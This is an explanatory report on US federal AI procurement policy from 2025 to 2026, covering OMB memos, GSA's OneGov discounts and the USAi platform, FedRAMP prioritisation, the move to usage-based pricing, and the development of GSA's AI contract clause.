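Under M-25-21, GSA must still test the software, assess its impact, monitor it, and train the people who operate it. The woman should still be able to get a human review and appeal, when appropriate, and to send feedback. But M-25-21 does not require GSA to tell her about the AI's role, offer her an alternative, or compare error rates between groups. Neither memo sets a maximum error rate.

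The purchasing rules changed too. Under M-24-18, a new contract for face-matching software should have required proof that it was accurate for different groups, and the NIST evaluation where practicable. M-25-22 requires the contract to let GSA test the software and follow M-25-21, but has no special terms for face matching.

GSA promised more than the new minimum. Whitman names Login.gov's face matching as a high-impact use and commits GSA to additional testing, human review and continuous monitoring, partly to "prevent algorithmic discrimination". If GSA also applied its "higher-impact" rules, the woman would have kept most of her earlier protections in September 2025, but they would have depended on GSA's own policy, which the agency could change even if OMB's memo stayed the same.

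## How GSA turned the new policy into faster adoption

The Trump order called for an AI plan but gave GSA no new assignments to replace Biden's. Section 4 gave the three White House officials who were reviewing Biden-era AI actions 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to write the plan with OMB's director and other officials. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (the "AI Action Plan") on July 23.

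To speed up the government's own use of AI, the plan called for an "AI procurement toolbox" led by GSA, according to Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). The toolbox was meant to let any agency choose easily among several companies' models. The plan also put GSA in charge of a programme for transferring AI tools between agencies. It aimed to give every federal employee whose work could benefit from a leading large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, access to one.

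The plan's recommendations could not appropriate money or give GSA new legal powers, so GSA had to act through its existing programmes and authority.

GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), a year-end blog post, presents the agency's AI work as support for the plan. The dates only partly support this. GSA had launched its discount programme, OneGov, in April 2025, and FedRAMP was already piloting a faster security review when the plan came out. USAi, GSA's shared AI platform, opened about three weeks after the plan, which is very little time to build one from scratch. The plan probably sped up work that GSA had already begun for other reasons and gave it a common purpose.

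### OneGov

OneGov stems more from Executive Order 14240, *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement*, than from Executive Order 14179. Trump signed Order 14240 on March 20, 2025. It was meant to cut costs by moving the buying of common goods and services from individual agencies to GSA and putting GSA in charge of government-wide technology contracts. It would have given GSA good reason to seek bulk discounts on software even without an order on AI.

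Agencies often buy software through resellers, and two agencies can pay different prices for the same product. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates directly with the software's maker and gets a discount that every agency can use. Each agency still decides whether to buy, places its own order and pays from its own budget.

GSA began with conventional software and added the main AI developers in August 2025, at prices close to zero. Anthropic charged $1 per user for its Claude models, and Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. The companies had a commercial reason to offer these prices, which no executive order could have forced them to accept, since staff who get used to a product are likely to want to keep it when the offer ends. By October 2026 agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing", according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep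 discounts* (2026).

The Trump order therefore contributed to OneGov indirectly. It made AI adoption a priority, which gave agencies a reason to accept the offers and made the government a more attractive customer.

### USAi

USAi is the closest thing GSA has built to the toolbox in the AI Action Plan. In its launch announcement, GSA described an "evaluation suite" where federal staff could chat with AI models, generate code and summarize documents at no cost to their agencies. The announcement's title linked the platform to the plan, so USAi is more clearly connected to the Trump order than OneGov is.

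USAi is meant to save agencies from repeating the same work. Before using a new system, an agency normally has to grant it an "authority to operate", a formal decision that the security risk is acceptable, and may then run a long trial. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued in an October 2026 webinar that AI advances so fast that a long trial can be pointless by the time it ends. GSA handles the purchasing and testing for USAi, so an agency's staff can start trying models immediately.

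Palmer called this "the boring work", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). He contrasted it with the government's move to cloud computing, which he said took decades. He also said agencies had been running separate pilots and repeatedly solving the same problems. His argument is plausible, but he is an official promoting the platform, and FedScoop gives no figures for how many agencies use USAi or how much time they have saved.

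### FedRAMP's second AI priority

On August 25, 2025, about six months after news broke that the Biden-era framework had ended, GSA announced that FedRAMP would again prioritize AI. The Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology heads, had requested this in an August 12 letter to FedRAMP's board. GSA also said the priority would help carry out the AI Action Plan. The legal basis for the priority predates both the letter and the plan, because Congress had already put FedRAMP into law through the FedRAMP Authorization Act.

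The new scheme covers only chat-based AI that federal workers would use routinely, whereas the 2024 framework also covered coding tools and image generators. A product must be an enterprise-grade service, have demand inside the government, and be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, the agency's main set of pre-negotiated contracts. Under the old points system, a start-up with no federal sales could qualify if enough agencies were interested, but now it must get onto the schedule first.

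The two schemes differ more in the review itself. In 2024, a prioritized product moved up the queue for the ordinary FedRAMP review. Under the new scheme, it goes through FedRAMP 20x, a pilot in which companies use automated checks to demonstrate their security. A company must be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months of qualifying. Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's deputy administrator, said 20x cut the time "from months to a few weeks". If that holds for AI products, the new priority helps vendors far more than the old one did.

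GSA's announcement came too early to include results. It reported 124 new FedRAMP authorizations so far in fiscal year 2025, but that figure covers every kind of cloud service and predates the AI priority, so it is not evidence of whether the scheme works. GSA also acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

### From free access to usage charges

USAi was free for federal agencies for about a year. At the start of September 2026, FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported a change on GSA's website. Agencies would now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", meaning a charge for the platform and the cost of the models their staff used. GSA did not give FedScoop the amounts before publication.

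The OneGov offers were running out at the same time:

| Product | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| USAi | Free | Platform fee plus usage costs, from September 2026 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Flat fee | Discounted usage-based pricing for 27 months |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per user, extended to October 31, 2026 | 40% discount on usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency, until November 15, 2026 | No details as of October 27, 2026 |

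OpenAI was the first to switch from a flat fee to a token-based discount, as *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reported on September 10. The new agreement runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*) and lasts 27 months (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). Anthropic extended its existing deal by one month, as *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported on September 17, and then made the same switch.

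Both companies now charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. An agency with 5,000 users could budget $5,000 under the old Claude offer. Its bill now depends on what those users do, and a few people running long automated tasks could account for much of it. FedScoop cited warnings from analyst firms Gartner and Forrester that such costs are hard to predict. GSA gave agencies a similar warning in its 2024 acquisition guide.

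GSA says the price now "scales with actual use", which is fairer to an agency that uses little AI. But agencies formed their habits when AI cost them almost nothing. M-25-22's protections against lock-in help an agency move its data to another supplier, though they do little for staff who rely on one product for their daily work.

### Savings and use

Robles (2026) reports in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* that OneGov had saved more than $1.6 billion by August 2026. OneGov also covers ordinary software, so the total does not measure AI savings alone. The figure also depends on what GSA compares its prices with. An agency that pays $1 for a product it would never have bought at the list price has gained a product but has not cut its spending.

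Anthropic's estimate for its new agreement has the same problem. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the savings at $1 billion. If that comes entirely from the 40% discount, the estimate assumes that governments will buy Claude usage that would cost $2.5 billion at full price, and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for it.

The evidence that use has grown is better, though much of it also comes from vendors. Anthropic reports that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude. It says that use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of its government product rose about eightfold from February to October 2026. The number of people using Claude cannot be calculated from these multiples, and the 500 organizations include state and local governments, which Trump's orders on federal agencies do not cover.

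Federal AI use was also rising before Trump returned to office. GAO found that 11 agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, nearly twice the 571 they listed in 2023, and that generative AI uses grew from 32 to 282. An agency can list a small experiment and a system serving thousands of people as one use each, so these counts are a poor measure of scale. But they show that later growth cannot all be credited to the Trump order or GSA's discounts.

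### The removal of Anthropic

In early 2026 GSA removed Anthropic from its AI offerings after Trump ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products. The removal came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and had nothing to do with Executive Order 14179. On August 27 federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the ban and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk were unlawful retaliation, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Anthropic's $1 OneGov offer was in force in September, and GSA expanded the agreement on October 27, when the company's legal battle with the Pentagon was still going on.

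### "Unbiased AI" and the first drafts of GSA's contract clause

While GSA was making AI easier to buy, the administration was adding conditions for the companies that sell it. On the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) analyses the plan alongside this order and two other AI orders. Order 14319 limits agencies to buying LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". An LLM should be truthful when asked for facts and politically neutral, without favouring what the order calls "ideological dogmas".

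Executive Order 14179 had already called for AI "free from ideological bias", but the binding requirement comes from Executive Order 14319. OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025 to tell agencies how to apply the principles in that second order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

GSA then tried to write standard terms for its own contracts, releasing a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. Purchasing staff would have had to include it in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The draft took its definition of American AI from M-25-22, so the clause draws on Executive Order 14179 as well as Executive Order 14319. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman discussed the draft alongside the recent order to stop using Anthropic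 and called the draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define contractors' obligations on AI.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, objected to nearly all of the draft, including its scope, definitions, treatment of intellectual property and rules on reporting incidents. It warned that needless burdens could drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

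GSA published a heavily revised draft in June. It focused on LLMs and on protecting government data, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as everything the government submits to the LLM and everything the LLM generates under the contract. The main contractor would have had to pass the draft's terms on to other companies in the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these companies could include model developers with no part in the main contract.

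The Professional Services Council, a contractors' group, welcomed several of the changes, including a narrower licence for the government and letting contractors keep their intellectual property (PSC, 2026). It still considered the flowdown rules unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked for a phased start. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported complaints from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia about matters including the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

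### The clause in force

GSA issued the clause on September 28, 2026 as a "class deviation", a standing departure from its purchasing regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into regulation. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from October 19. They can also add it to existing contracts. An executive order signed on September 29 directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). GSA pages renamed since then use "SI", but the clause kept the older term.

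Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe substantial changes from the June draft:

| Subject | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those in which an LLM would process government data | Purchases of products in which an LLM is a material feature; contractors' internal tools are generally excluded |
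| Companies the terms flow down to | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, according to their role | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political content | No embedding of "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the LLM accurate and objective |
| Suspending an LLM | Until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem | At any time |

The first three changes help vendors, while the last gives the government more power. Executive Order 14319 requires contracts to charge vendors that break the rules for the cost of decommissioning an LLM. GSA also capped what a contractor can owe for this at 25% of the value of the affected order if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings.

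A contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and a material change that makes an LLM more biased, less truthful or less well guarded within seven days. OMB had dropped a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious AI incidents when it replaced M-24-18. GSA has partly restored that requirement, though a violation of a contract clause is not the same as an AI incident. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms in a vendor's standard terms of service.

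Contractors need not pass the limits on foreign control down to developers of "fully open" models, who publish their code and training data as well as the finished model. This exception does not cover open-weight models, which include many of the best-known open models. The narrower flowdown rule may help developers of open-weight models more, because it does not seem to cover a company that only publishes a model and never handles government data.

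The clause also protects records of how the government uses AI. For example, a log of an agency's questions to a chatbot could reveal what the agency is investigating, even if no single question is sensitive. The new definition closely follows a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University.

Tillipman said "Hallelujah" when GSA removed most of the language on unbiased AI, as Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). The change is smaller than it looks, because the clause's new wording about "scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledging uncertainty comes almost word for word from the truthfulness principle in Executive Order 14319, and contractors must still hand over documents about the principles on request. GSA did drop the neutrality principle's ban and soften the duty to "reasonable efforts".

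The government can also test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause leaves open to interpretation. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the clause left some room for similar pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did. Because the government can suspend an LLM at any time, an official would not need to prove a breach to apply this pressure.

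GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update on November 6, 2026. It has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but had not set a date for the rulemaking when it issued the clause.
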